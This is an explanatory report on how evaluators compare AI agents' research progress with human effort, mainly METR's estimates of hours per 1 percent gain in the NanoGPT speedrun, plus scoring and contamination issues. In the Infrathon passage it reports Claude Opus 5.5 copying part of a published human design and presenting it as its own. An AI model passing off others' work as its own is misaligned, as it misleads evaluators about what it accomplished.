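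Human teams competed on most of these applications in the original competitions, but their programs typically ran for hours on clusters of machines. Liu and colleagues reduced the workloads to fit on one machine, so the teams' old times can't serve as a baseline, and a score of 67.4 percent can't be converted into an amount of human work.

*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to METR's most important criterion, because all 25 of its tasks involve software that people use to train and run AI models. Agents have 12 or 24 hours per task. The overall results rank six models against one another, but the tasks draw on existing projects, so researchers can often compare the agents' work with expert code.

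In one task, the agent has to compress the KV cache, the stored intermediate results that a model reuses as it generates a video. A published human design compressed the cache by a factor of 6.82 on average. In 24 hours, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 19.86, with better video quality. This is a strong result against real research code, but the human design gives us a result for only one amount of effort. Its creators might have tripled the compression with another week of work, or they might already have been near their limit.

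Published solutions are also easy for an agent to find. In an early submission on this task, Claude Opus 5.5 downloaded part of the human design from the internet and presented it as its own, and a checking system rejected it. Verification can take a lot of compute too. In another task, Hu and colleagues gave the agent one H100 and used seven to test its submissions.

### Mathematical and research records

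Some of the best-known AI results are improvements on records in mathematics and computer science. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and repeatedly revise programs, found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Volker Strassen's 1969 method. The number of multiplications is a very clear measure, and a computer can check the answer almost instantly.

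Estimating how much human work this improvement is worth is much harder. The two methods are 56 years apart, but nobody recorded how many mathematicians looked for a better one or for how long. The result would represent an enormous amount of effort if thousands of people had tried hard, but perhaps only a few months if most had assumed that 49 was the limit and worked on something else. The history also has too few steps for an evaluator to estimate what an extra month of human work would have achieved.

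METR raises this problem about both AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover, a method that keeps training a language model while it works on a problem. METR adds that people are more likely to report successes than failures. If a system tries 50 problems and improves the record on two, a reader who hears only about those two will overestimate the system. This bias is easier to avoid with the speedrun, because an evaluator who starts an agent on it has to report the result whatever it is.

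TTT-Discover also has a result on a problem with a known time limit, the four-hour AtCoder contest AHC039, where contestants wrote programs to draw a polygon under certain constraints. Wizwand's *Heuristic Competitive Programming on AtCoder Heuristic Contest 039* lists TTT-Discover's score as 567,057 and the best human's as 566,997. This lead of about 0.01 percent may be worth very little human time. Imajuku and colleagues note that contestants often beat a contest's best score when they keep working on the problem afterwards. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) reports that another agent's program also beat the human winner of AHC039.

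Published research provides similar records. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026) compares agents with the strongest algorithms people have designed for two classic problems, the travelling salesman problem and a form of factory scheduling. People have studied both problems for a long time, so these algorithms are hard to beat, but there is no count of the hours spent on that research.

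*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) took 20 tasks from 17 machine-learning papers and scored agents on a scale where the weakest valid solution gets 0 and the best published result gets 1. Agents beat the published result on four tasks and fell short on the other 16. The tasks closely resemble AI research, but the scale includes only one human result, at 1. A score of 0.5 could therefore represent anything from a small fraction of the researchers' work to nearly all of it.

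### Estimates in place of records

Instead of searching for records of hours worked, evaluators can ask experts to estimate how long a task would take. *EdgeBench* (July 2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed research group, has 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, mathematics and games. A human expert would need an estimated 57.2 hours per task on average, and up to 320. Timing one expert on every task would take about 7,700 hours.

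These estimates reach well beyond the eight hours of most timed tasks and include kinds of work that no public contest covers. But they are less certain than measured times, and they measure different things. The office tasks are estimated to take an experienced professional about three full days, while the estimates for the games count the tens of hours that good players usually spend learning the rules and mechanics. A game that takes 40 hours to master and a report that takes 40 hours to write may be very different challenges for an agent.

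*EdgeBench* has much more detailed data on the agents. Each one worked for at least 12 hours per task, and the researchers tracked its best score throughout. Averaged over all the tasks, the scores closely followed this curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S(t) is the agent's best score after t hours, S_max is the score it approaches over time, and t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of S_max. The exponent β sets how steeply the score rises. For an agent with S_max = 60, t_mid = 3 hours and β = 1, the formula gives 30 points after 3 hours, 48 after 12 and about 53 after 24. Most of the gains come early, and doubling the time from 12 hours to 24 adds only about 5 points.

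There is no such curve for people. An estimate of 57 hours doesn't show what an expert would have achieved after 10 or 30 hours, so an evaluator can't use it to look up how long an agent's partial progress would have taken a person. The speedrun's records do provide intermediate results.

The agents' scores on individual tasks often stayed flat for hours and then jumped, but the average over 134 tasks was smooth. Evaluators might be able to average irregular human records in the same way, if they could find enough of them with some information about effort.

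| Record | What it supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | Dated improvements with code and one clear measure | Recorded hours, and regular progress in autumn 2026 |
| AtCoder contests | A time limit and a full ranking of contestants | Hours worked in long contests, and progress after the deadline |
| Kaggle competitions | Rankings against human teams on varied problems | Hours worked, and a medal standard that is the same everywhere |
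| Optimised code | Expert solutions that evaluators can run and measure | Hours worked, and how much further experts could have gone |
| Mathematical and research records | The best known human result | Hours worked, failed attempts and regular progress |
| *EdgeBench* estimates | Approximate hours for long tasks in many fields | Measured human times and partial human results |

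## How many hours of human work does an improvement cost?

Nobody logged their hours in the NanoGPT speedrun, so evaluators have to estimate them. In July 2026, METR did this for the 82 records from May 2024 to April 2026. It asked two contributors how long some of their records had taken, had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record, and used the contributors' answers to correct the model's estimates. The result is a human effort curve, an estimate of how much progress people made for a given number of hours or dollars.

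### Six records, 142 hours

The two contributors had together set 25 of the 82 records. METR interviewed them informally about how they worked, what they paid for computing, and how long they had spent on six of the records. METR chose those six to cover different kinds of improvement. The last column below shows the hours divided by the improvement.

| Record | Cut in training time | Hours (contributor's range) | Hours per 1% |
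|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 (20 to 35) | 36 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 (12 to 24) | 53 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 (3 to 8) | 4 |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 (30 to 60) | 20 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 (20 to 40) | 12 |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 (20 to 40) | 9 |
| All six | 9.8% | 142 (105 to 207) | 14.5 |

The hours of work needed for a 1 percent improvement varied 14-fold. Record 43 was a one-line change from an existing paper, and it worked after about two attempts. Record 38 also came from a paper, but its contributor spent most of a couple of days on tuning that brought no benefit until a lucky change to the learning rate produced a 0.3 percent gain. Record 34 took about 20 hours of studying the validation text and the model's attention heads, mostly on ideas that failed, and then three to five hours of tuning. Record 58's contributor tried about 30 ideas over roughly three days of the Christmas break, and one worked.

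It isn't always clear which hours to count. The contributor behind record 46 reported 40 hours, but was also writing a blog post about batch sizes and read nearly every relevant paper, some of which they would have read even without working on the record.

The average varies less than the individual figures. Leaving out any one of the six records gives an average between 13 and 17 hours per 1 percent improvement. Using the low end of every range gives 11 hours, and using the high end gives 21. However, the figures come from two successful people's recollections, which cover 7 percent of the records.

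### An AI judge for the other records

To cover the whole history, METR used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge. METR gave the model each record's code changes, pull request discussion and timing logs, and asked how long one experienced engineer would have needed to develop the improvement from the previous record's code. The model had to estimate the hours separately for research, programming and experiments, leaving out time spent waiting for training runs.

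A finished solution looks easier than it was to find, so METR warned the judge in its prompt that a five-line change might follow weeks of theory and failed experiments. To test for consistency, METR had the judge estimate the hours behind some records in two ways, once from the overall change and once by adding up estimates for the individual steps in the code's history. The two sets of estimates agreed well, with a correlation of 0.88.

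The judge's estimates averaged 13 hours per record and 10 hours per 1 percent improvement, but their consistency doesn't show that they are accurate. For the six records from the interviews, its estimates totaled about 90 hours, while the contributors had reported 142. The contributor behind record 46 remembered 40 hours of work, but the judge estimated about 7 because all that reading and experimenting had ended in a small patch.

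METR corrected for this by multiplying all the judge's estimates by 142/90, or about 1.58. To see how much this factor depended on the choice of records, METR drew six records at random many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the factor each time (a bootstrap). The 95 percent interval ran from 1.07 to 2.62. After the correction, a 1 percent improvement takes 10 × 1.58, or about 16 hours, with an interval of 11 to 26 hours. That interval doesn't account for contributors misremembering their hours, or for work that neither they nor the judge counted.

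The interviews gave about 14 hours per 1 percent and the corrected judge gave 16, but METR had scaled the judge's estimates to match the interviews, so the two figures were bound to be close. The judge's uncorrected figure of 10 hours is a more independent check. It suggests little more than that the interview estimate is of the right order of magnitude.

A single factor also can't correct the judge's errors on individual records. METR describes the relationship between the judge's estimates and the contributors' as weak. All six records come from the range 34 to 58, so they don't show whether the judge underestimated the earliest records by as much or more.

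### From hours to dollars

Multiplying the judge's average of 13 hours by 82 records and by 1.58 gives a little under 1,700 hours. METR's own total is about 1,650. METR priced this work at $150 an hour, equivalent to a $300,000 annual salary for a junior AI researcher, for a total of about $250,000 for the whole contest. At the same wage, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500 per 1 percent and later used to rate agents.

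The total and the cost per 1 percent should agree with each other, and they do once the percentages are compounded. Each cut of 1 percent applies to a slightly shorter time than the one before, so after n cuts the remaining fraction of the original time is 0.99ⁿ. Since record 19, contributors had reduced the time by 57 percent, leaving 43 percent:

n = ln 0.43 / ln 0.99 ≈ 84

At 16 hours each, 84 steps take about 1,350 hours. On METR's curve, contributors had spent about $50,000 by record 19, equivalent to some 330 hours. The total is 1,680 hours, within 2 percent of METR's. Multiplying 57 by 16 would give 912 hours, which misses about a third of the work after record 19.

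The cost of an improvement rose sharply after record 19. Before then, METR estimates, a 1 percent improvement took about 1.3 hours of work, or around $200. Contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to about 3 in those first 330 hours of work, then to under a minute and a half over the next 1,350 hours.

### Why early progress looks so cheap

The early contributors were mostly applying other people's research. In April 2026, METR rated the first 77 records with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The ratings covered how far each idea was from obvious (its depth) and whether contributors invented it in the contest, adapted it from other work or imported it unchanged (its provenance).

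Depth had four levels. A shallow change applies a library or adjusts a setting, such as lowering a cap on the model's raw outputs from 30 to 15 in record 18. A moderate change, such as record 46's schedule for changing the batch size during training, takes some expertise. A deep change is a new idea or a surprising use of an old one. METR reserved the top level, breakthrough, for research that others went on to adopt widely, and gave the Muon optimizer as its example.

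Shallow and moderate records together made training about 21 times as fast, out of a total 31-fold speedup. Record 12 cut training time by 30 percent with FlexAttention, a newly released PyTorch tool for programming attention efficiently. The tool is sophisticated, but the contributor mainly had to move the existing code over to it.

The results for provenance are similar. Imported ideas made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ideas 1.6 times. These factors multiply to about 32, which matches the total speedup of 31 apart from rounding. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions.

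*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) lists the gains from some of these ideas. Muon cut the time by 21 percent, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. A bundle of known techniques, including a different activation function (the step that makes a layer's output nonlinear), gave a gain of 32 percent. Extra connections between distant layers, an idea adapted from image models that had used it since 2015, gave 8 percent. Muon, the best invention of the early contest, therefore produced a smaller gain than the bundle of known techniques, though it probably took far more work.

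METR's July analysis combined the provenance labels with the judge's hour estimates. An imported idea took about 2 hours of work per 1 percent improvement, and an invented one took roughly eight times as long. As contributors ran out of techniques to borrow, they had to invent more of their own, and the average time per 1 percent improvement rose.

The eightfold gap is less certain than this explanation suggests. METR's prompt included each record's classification and told the judge to allow more exploration time for inventions, so some of the gap may come from the instructions. The gap doesn't appear in the interviews. Of the six records they cover, record 38, which METR's judge classed as imported, took the most hours per 1 percent, while record 58, an invention, took the second fewest. The three records that drew on outside papers averaged 17 hours per 1 percent, and the other three averaged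 13. Six records are too few to contradict the pattern, but there is better evidence that imported ideas produce large gains than that they take few hours, because the gains are based on measured training times.

METR's total leaves out the work behind imported ideas, such as the hours PyTorch's developers spent on FlexAttention. The later records have the same gap, though it is smaller. In July METR described the records since January 2025 as mostly original, but its April classification lists two-thirds of them as using adapted or imported ideas.

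Whether this omission matters depends on the comparison. An agent has been trained on much of the literature that the contributors read, so an evaluator can reasonably leave the earlier research out of both sides. But $250,000 is not the full cost of discovering how to train this model 33 times as fast.

### Failed attempts

The list of records contains only successes. In April, METR identified this problem as survivorship bias, the error of judging a process only by its successful attempts. If ten people try something and one succeeds in 20 hours, the record includes those 20 hours but not the time the other nine spent.

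METR's estimate does include some failures. Both contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, and they counted at least some of that time in their answers, such as the 20 hours of exploration for record 34. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* similarly advises having 20 bad ideas first and learning from them, and testing any plausible idea quickly instead of trying to predict whether it will work.

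The Yale team's record shows that a small gain can take a lot of work. At METR's rate, an improvement of 0.6 seconds, or about 0.7 percent, should take about 12 hours. But the three students had worked through about two dozen ideas, and 12 hours would leave half an hour for each, including writing the code, fixing it and studying the results.

*modded nanoGPT WR* doesn't report the team's hours, but half an hour per idea is hard to believe. The students tried several optimizers that keep long-running averages, and found that a run of about 1,500 steps was too short for the averages to become useful. They also tried training on shorter passages first, which made individual steps faster, but recompiling the model at each change of length took more time than the faster steps saved. Several other ideas had bugs in their first versions, which the team had to fix before it could tell whether the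 ideas helped. The final submission changed only about 15 lines of code, and a judge who saw only those lines would have little chance of recognizing the other work.

The students were also newcomers. One of METR's interviewees spent about 70 hours on a first record, mostly learning the code and the submission process, and about 10 minutes on the latest, which was unusually quick. The estimates from METR's judge are for an experienced engineer, so they leave out most of this learning time, which an employer would have to pay for if it assigned someone new to the problem.

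### People who never set a record

The Yale team's failures are public because its last idea worked. Other people may have tried for weeks and submitted nothing. METR acknowledges that leaving them out makes its estimate too low, but is somewhat reassured that 10 of the 38 contributors produced 90 percent of the speedup. That figure covers only successful contributors, so it can't be used to estimate how many others tried and failed.

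If 50 people had each spent 20 hours on the problem after record 19 without improving the record, they would add 1,000 hours to the 1,350 for that period, and the time per 1 percent improvement would rise from 16 hours to 28. The estimate should include those hours if it is meant to represent what a company would pay for an improvement, because a company can't hire only the people who will succeed.

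The history also includes the lull between January and July 2025. People may have lost interest and done almost no work in those months, or they may have kept trying and failing, which would mean a lot of uncounted work. The dates fit either explanation, and the judge had no pull requests from which to estimate the hours.

### Background thinking and help from AI

Contributors also think about the speedrun when they aren't working on a particular record. METR left this time out of its estimate and gives two very different figures for it. According to the main text, one contributor spent "several days across a year" thinking about ideas and chatting with others. The appendix gives about 500 hours, which the contributor considered to be spread over 18 records.

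If "several days" means 40 hours, it adds about 2 hours per record and hardly changes the result. Five hundred hours would add 28 per record. For the six records in the interviews, the total would rise from 142 hours to about 310, and the time per 1 percent improvement from 14.5 hours to about 32. Adding 28 hours to each of the 63 records after record 19 would bring their total to about 3,100 hours, or 37 hours and $5,500 per 1 percent. That estimate is probably too high, since only one person gave such a figure and that person may be unusually devoted to the contest. But this item, which METR omitted, could add more hours than METR counted for the same period.

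AI assistance also affects the estimate. The Yale students found some of their ideas in research sessions with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, although the record is a human one. METR's *Q* (2026), an August survey of whether AI has sped up discovery, calls it conceivable that unreported AI use explained the speedrun's faster progress in late 2025 and early 2026. If so, some of the 16 hours were worked with AI help, and the same work would have taken longer without it. An evaluator using this baseline would then be comparing agents partly with AI-assisted work.

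Computing costs are a smaller problem. The two interviewees each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on processors across all their records, less than a tenth of what their labour was worth at the wage METR used. One told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR therefore left these costs out.

The wage of $150 an hour is only a convention. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* is by a contributor who worked on the contest in free time, had a job outside AI and had been studying language models for only six months. Nobody paid such contributors that wage. At $100 an hour, the 16 hours would cost $1,600, and at $300 they would cost $4,800. Hours are therefore the better unit for describing the contest, while dollars allow a comparison with an agent's computing bill. When METR rated agents, it also tried $1,000 and $10,000 per 1 percent to see how much the choice mattered.

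### Does each further improvement cost more?

A single cost of 16 hours makes sense only if the cost stays about the same as the record improves. Economists often study this question with a model that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is efficiency, which in the speedrun is one divided by the training time. The left side is its growth rate. I is the amount of research effort at a given moment, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much it helps to have more people working at once. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress, for example because people duplicate one another's work.

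The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises. If people keep working at the same rate, the hours they need for the next 1 percent improvement are proportional to A^β. When β = 1, doubling the efficiency doubles those hours, and when β = 0, they stay the same at any efficiency.

METR estimated β from the fall in training time from 3 minutes to 1.5, which doubled efficiency. A 1 percent improvement still took about the same amount of work, so 2^β must be close to 1 and β close to zero. The judge's estimates showed no trend over time, even though METR had told it that later code was more complicated and took longer to change. The interviewees agreed that finding improvements had not become quicker with experience, because better tools and intuition were roughly offset by a growing scarcity of good ideas.

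Because of that cancellation, the problem itself may have become harder even though β was near zero for these contributors over this period. Better AI tools could also have hidden some of the added difficulty. The Yale students thought the existing code was close to the best possible in nearly every direction they tried, because a replacement for any part had to outperform code that had been carefully tuned for months. They succeeded by adding something new instead. METR was surprised that the amount of work needed for an improvement stayed stable, and doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

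Cunningham and Shetty's model offers one way to understand a stable cost. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples, and each hour of searching finds a fixed share of those that remain:

apples remaining = e^(−r_H × x_H)

Here x_H is human effort and r_H is the rate at which people find apples. Each hour of work removes the same percentage of the remaining apples, so people pick fewer per hour as the tree empties. If training time is proportional to the number of apples left, each 1 percent cut takes the same number of hours. At 16 hours per 1 percent, halving the training time takes 69 steps, or about 1,100 hours, from any starting point. But the model has no minimum training time. If the hardware or the task sets one, a 1 percent cut must take more hours as contributors approach it.

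### What researchers have found in other fields

Bloom, Jones and colleagues treat economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. They found that in many fields the number has risen substantially while research productivity has fallen sharply, so steady growth has needed more and more effort. They estimate β at about 3.1 for the whole US economy.

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tested several ways of estimating these models. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers check proposed changes by playing versions of the program against each other on a shared system that records the number of tests each day. These counts gave the researchers a continuous measure of effort, which the speedrun doesn't have. They measured output by converting gains in the program's chess rating into the computing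 power those gains would save at a fixed level of play.

They estimated β at 0.476 and λ at 0.392. This value of λ means that doubling the number of daily tests speeds up progress by about 31 percent. They divided λ by β to get r, the return to research effort, of 0.825. In steady growth, a 1 percent increase in research effort eventually goes with an r percent increase in efficiency.

A common shortcut is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. Stockfish's efficiency had grown by 55 percent a year and its number of tests by 23 percent, which gives an r of about 2.4, almost three times the more careful estimate. The shortcut can mislead unless both quantities grow steadily. Erdil and colleagues also warn that effort may respond to progress as well as cause it. If people run more tests whenever a project looks promising, the data can make effort seem more or less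 productive than it is. Speedrun contributors may also put in more effort when the record starts to improve.

For four other kinds of software, the researchers had much less evidence. They combined an average rate of improvement with the number of people who had published papers in the field. Their median estimates of r were 1.08 for linear programming (finding the best solution under linear constraints), 1.44 for computer vision, 1.58 for reinforcement learning and 3.54 for programs that solve logic problems. The ranges were wide. For linear programming, the 90 percent interval ran from 0.25 to 3.1, or from strongly diminishing returns to very high ones.

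*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, summarises these results as a return of about 1.25 for software and uses the equivalent of β = 0.32, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten. The next table shows what each value of β would mean if a 1 percent improvement takes 16 hours today.

| Source of β | β | Hours per 1% after efficiency doubles | Hours per 1% after a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
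| METR, speedrun | about 0 | 16 | 16 |
| *GATE*, software | 0.32 | 20 | 33 |
| Erdil and colleagues, Stockfish | 0.476 | 22 | 48 |
| Bloom and colleagues, US economy | 3.1 | 137 | about 20,000 |

METR's data cover one doubling. Over that range, the software estimates predict that the hours needed per improvement rise by only 25 to 39 percent. An increase that small could easily go unnoticed when the hours come from a judge that missed more than 80 percent of the work on one record. METR's finding is good evidence against a steep rise like the one for the US economy, but much weaker evidence that the speedrun differs from Stockfish. If β were zero, r would be infinite, far above anything Erdil and colleagues found.

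The estimate of r also depends heavily on which research counts as effort. In METR's figures, which count hours from May 2024, total hours rose about fivefold after record 19 and efficiency rose 2.3-fold, giving an r of about 0.5. If the total also included a hypothetical 10,000 hours of earlier research, the contributors would have increased it by only 13 percent, and r would be about 7. The US data have a different weakness, because research effort and productivity rose together so closely that 67 years of figures are about as informative for separating β from λ as three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that the measured effort had no effect.

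Records in other fields show why it is risky to assume that a stable number of hours per improvement will stay stable for long. In its August survey, METR found that the chess engine Stockfish had gained around 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of speeding up. But progress has nearly stopped on a central problem in matrix multiplication, which is to find the exponent that describes how fast the number of operations must grow with the size of the matrices. By METR's count, mathematicians lowered the best proved value from 2.8074 to 2.3755 between 1969 and 1990, but six improvements since 2010 have lowered it by a total of just 0.0024.

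The speedrun has since departed from the trend in the opposite direction. Brunborg's record of October 2026 cut the remaining time by 83 percent, equivalent to about 176 successive 1 percent reductions. At 16 hours each, those would take about 2,800 hours, more than METR's estimate for the first 82 records combined. The 16-hour figure is therefore useful mainly for improvements of a few percent to the records of 2025 and early 2026, the period METR derived it from.

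## Where in the history should an agent start, and how is its progress scored?

An estimate such as 16 hours per 1 percent applies to one stretch of a contest's history. To use it, an evaluator has to pick the record the agent will start from, which determines how hard the task is and how much of the answer the agent may already know. The evaluator also has to choose how to score progress. The same result can be 8 percent of human progress or 2.5 percent, depending on which human results the calculation includes.

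### From one record to the next

The shortest tasks cover a single step in the history. Zhao and colleagues made 19 of them from the speedrun's first 21 records, leaving out one step whose gain came entirely from a PyTorch upgrade. The agent receives the training script of one record and has 20 attempts, each limited to one hour, to match the speed of the next.

Most versions of the task include a hint about what the human contributor changed, written as pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English), a plain-text description, or a summary in the style of a short research paper. With a hint, the task measures whether an agent can implement someone else's idea. Without one, the agent has to find its own improvement, and any faster script counts, even if it has nothing in common with the next record.

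All 19 tasks start from working human code, so a mistake on one doesn't affect the next. Zhao and colleagues also tried a harder version in which the agent had to build on its own earlier scripts. With all the hints, it recovered about 60 percent of the first speedup, about 20 percent of the second and none of the third. When an agent started from the human code instead, it recovered about 60 percent of the second speedup.

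### Longer stretches and the latest record

An evaluator can also give the agent one old record, let it make any improvements, and compare the total with what people achieved over the following months. Prime Intellect describes one such test, NanoGPT-Bench, from the AI company Intology. Agents have about 2.7 days on a machine with eight H100s and no internet access, and the benchmark compares their progress with five months of human progress. An agent can do well with ideas entirely different from the ones people had. Human improvement over several months is also large compared with timing errors, while the improvement from a single record may not be.

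If the agent starts from the current record, any real improvement sets a new record. *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) argues that benchmarks should advance a field as well as rank models. In August 2025 the researchers gave the leading speedrun code to a system running on OpenAI's o3, and the system wrote about 900 programs. The best one trained the model in 172.7 seconds, while the record was 175.2 seconds.

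That improvement can't be expressed as a share of later human progress, because no later human records existed yet. An evaluator can only convert it to hours of human work at an average rate. At 16 hours per 1 percent, the 2.5 seconds would equal about 23 hours.

People also keep working while the agents run. In Prime Intellect's May 2026 experiment on the optimizer track, the human record overtook the agents between sessions. The agents could read public pull requests, and the version that finally beat the human record relied on Contra-Muon, an optimizer a human contributor posted there. Its step count therefore reflects both the agent's work and other people's. In a separate session, the agents could pursue only ideas that passed a novelty check, and they failed to improve on the baseline.

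A poor starting solution may hold an agent back. In *SpeedrunBench* (2026), agents try to finish video games as fast as possible, either by improving an existing route or by planning their own. They could improve even a nearly optimal route, but they did worse when given a slow route than when they planned their own. If slow training code has the same effect, an agent that starts from a slow 2024 script might do better by writing a new one, and its score from the old script would understate its ability.

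### Fraction of speedup recovered

For single steps, Zhao and colleagues divide the time the agent saved by the time the next record saved:

fraction of speedup recovered = (tᵢ − t′) / (tᵢ − tᵢ₊₁)

Here tᵢ is the time of the starting record, tᵢ₊₁ is the time of the next record and t′ is the agent's time. If the starting record takes 180 seconds, the next one takes 170 and the agent reaches 175, the score is (180 − 175) / (180 − 170), or 50 percent. An agent that reached 165 seconds would score 150 percent, and one that slowed the program to 185 would score −50 percent.

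An agent's overall score is the average over all the records, so each record counts equally, however much time it saved. For example, if a benchmark has only two tasks, and the next record saved 100 seconds in one and 1 second in the other, each task makes up half the score.

| | Score on the 100-second step | Score on the 1-second step | Average | Share of all 101 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
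| Agent A | 10% | 100% | 55% | 11% |
| Agent B | 100% | 10% | 55% | 99% |

Equal weights give the two agents the same score, although agent B saved about nine times as much training time. Equal weights may still be reasonable if the aim is to measure human work. METR used an AI judge to estimate the hours behind each record, and these estimates had essentially no correlation with the size of the speedup. If a record that saved 1 second took people as long as one that saved 100 seconds, the two agents did recover similar amounts of work. But the judge was unreliable on individual records, so this is only weak support for equal weights.

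Small steps also make the score noisy. When the next record is only one second faster, a half-second error in timing the agent changes the task's score by 50 percentage points.

The type of average can change the ranking too. On the ordinary average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini. Zhao and colleagues also calculated an interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results. By that measure, Claude scored close to zero because it had written a few very good scripts and many that crashed.

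### Share of the gap closed

Prime Intellect used a similar score in August 2026, but applied it to the whole distance between a baseline and the best human result on the optimizer track. The baseline took 3,290 training steps, the human result took 2,600, and the best agent reached 2,726:

share of the gap closed = (3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 / 690 = 81.7%

The share of the gap an agent closes depends on where the gap starts and ends. The contest's organisers had accepted the baseline at 3,250 steps, but it needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's stricter test. Measuring from 3,250 instead of 3,290 hardly changes the best agent's share, which becomes 80.6 percent. But it lowers the share of an agent that reached only 3,234 steps from 8.1 percent to 2.5 percent.

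The organisers had not yet accepted the human result of 2,600 steps. If that method also needed 40 more steps to pass the stricter test, the share of the gap closed by the best agent would rise to 86.8 percent. The date of the human target affects the score even more. In mid-May the best human result was 2,990 steps, and the same agent would have closed 188 percent of the gap to that result.

The agent's share of the gap can also differ from its share of the human hours. If people needed the same number of hours for every 1 percent reduction in steps, the agent's share of the hours would be ln(3,290 / 2,726) / ln(3,290 / 2,600), or about 80 percent, close to its share of the gap. But if each further 100 steps took people twice as many hours as the previous 100, its share of the hours would be only 41 percent. METR's estimate that the hours needed per 1 percent improvement stay steady comes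 from the timed track, so it doesn't settle which assumption is closer to the truth on the optimizer track.

Both scores also depend on how many times the evaluator runs each agent. Prime Intellect found that two runs of the same model in the same harness were typically about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, which is 8 percent of the gap. For most models, it started at least three runs and continued only the most promising one. If results follow a normal distribution, the best of three runs will be about 40 steps ahead of an average run after 24 hours. The published scores therefore show what a model can do with several tries, and a single run would usually do worse.

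### Old records and memorised solutions

Starting an agent from an old record leaves plenty of later human progress to compare it with, but the agent may already know, from training or the internet, how people made that progress. Evaluators call this contamination. They can cut off internet access during a run, but they can't remove what the model learned in training.

METR ran into this problem when it started agents from record 12, a five-minute record from November 2024. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, wrote early in its run that it would "apply known speedrun improvements". It began with value embeddings, an idea from record 14 that feeds extra information about each token into some of the attention layers. Later it called doing part of the calculation with less precise numbers, an idea from record 19, a "known big speedup".

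OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never mentioned remembering anything, but it made changes very similar to those in records 18, 22 and 24. METR could not tell whether these changes came from memory. An agent could easily find record 18's lower cap on the model's raw outputs, for example, by trying different values. METR concluded that contamination had probably improved the results considerably, and left these runs out of its main analysis.

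METR also asked models directly about the records. Opus 4.7 and the newer Opus 4.8 could both name improvements from records 13, 14 and 18. METR then moved the starting point to record 78, from March 2026, which was later than the training data of every model it tested except Opus 4.8. No model, including Opus 4.8, showed any knowledge of the records after 78 when asked about them.

This is fairly good evidence for Opus 4.8, because the same kind of question had revealed its knowledge of older records. It doesn't completely rule out contamination, since a model may fail to recall a solution when asked and still be more likely to try it when it sees the code.

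A statistical test doesn't have to rely on what a model can recall. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to rediscover published findings, compares scores on research from before and after each model's training cutoff. On easy tasks, an agent running on GPT-5 scored 61.8 for older research and 61.6 for newer. Scores were higher for older research on medium tasks and for newer research on hard tasks. Across 40 tasks and two models, scores were not consistently higher for older research, but with so few tasks at each level, the test could have missed a moderate advantage.

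The same test would be hard to apply to the speedrun. Zhao and colleagues found that agents tended to do worse on later records, which are harder and less likely to be in a model's training data. Either factor could cause a drop in scores after the cutoff, and there are too few records to compare old and new ones of equal difficulty.

Other historical contests carry the same risk. *AgentGA* (2026), which tests agents on past Kaggle competitions, warns that models may have been trained on the discussions and winning code from some of these competitions. It recommends reading its results as the performance of a system with whatever public knowledge its model has. Comparisons are fairer when every system uses the same model, but one system may still make better use of what the model learned in training.

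### Recent records and other agents' work

Starting from a more recent record reduces the risk of memorised solutions, but that record may already include improvements made by AI. METR compares this to starting partway along another agent's progress curve. If agents tend to find the same kinds of improvement, earlier agents will have already found the easiest ones, and the new agent will seem less capable than it is.

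For example, METR (2026) reported in April that an agent system called Station earned one of the speedrun's AI-credited records after finding that the compiled training code had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. An agent that starts from an earlier record could find that bug and get credit for it, but one that starts from a later record can't, even if it would have spotted the bug at once.

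The first record that credits an AI agent is number 32, from late 2025. To avoid AI contributions, an evaluator would have to start from record 31 or earlier, but a model trained on data up to January 2026 could then have seen some of the later human records. Record 78 comes after all four AI-credited records that METR counted. METR accepted this and expected its agents to make less progress than they would have from purely human code.

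The conflict gets worse as agents improve and developers train models on newer data. In June 2026, a system from the AI developer Recursive cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34 (Wang 2026, *@ypwang61*). That 3 percent cut is larger than most recent human records. Anyone who starts a new model from a later record will be testing it on code this system has already improved.

### Ideas from the literature

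An agent may have learned the ideas behind the contest's code without ever seeing the code. METR distinguishes between direct contamination, which comes from public code, and indirect contamination, which comes from published research. Starting at the latest record reduces direct contamination, but indirect contamination is harder to rule out. For example, an agent that starts from a record that predates the Muon optimizer may have learned about Muon from papers alone.

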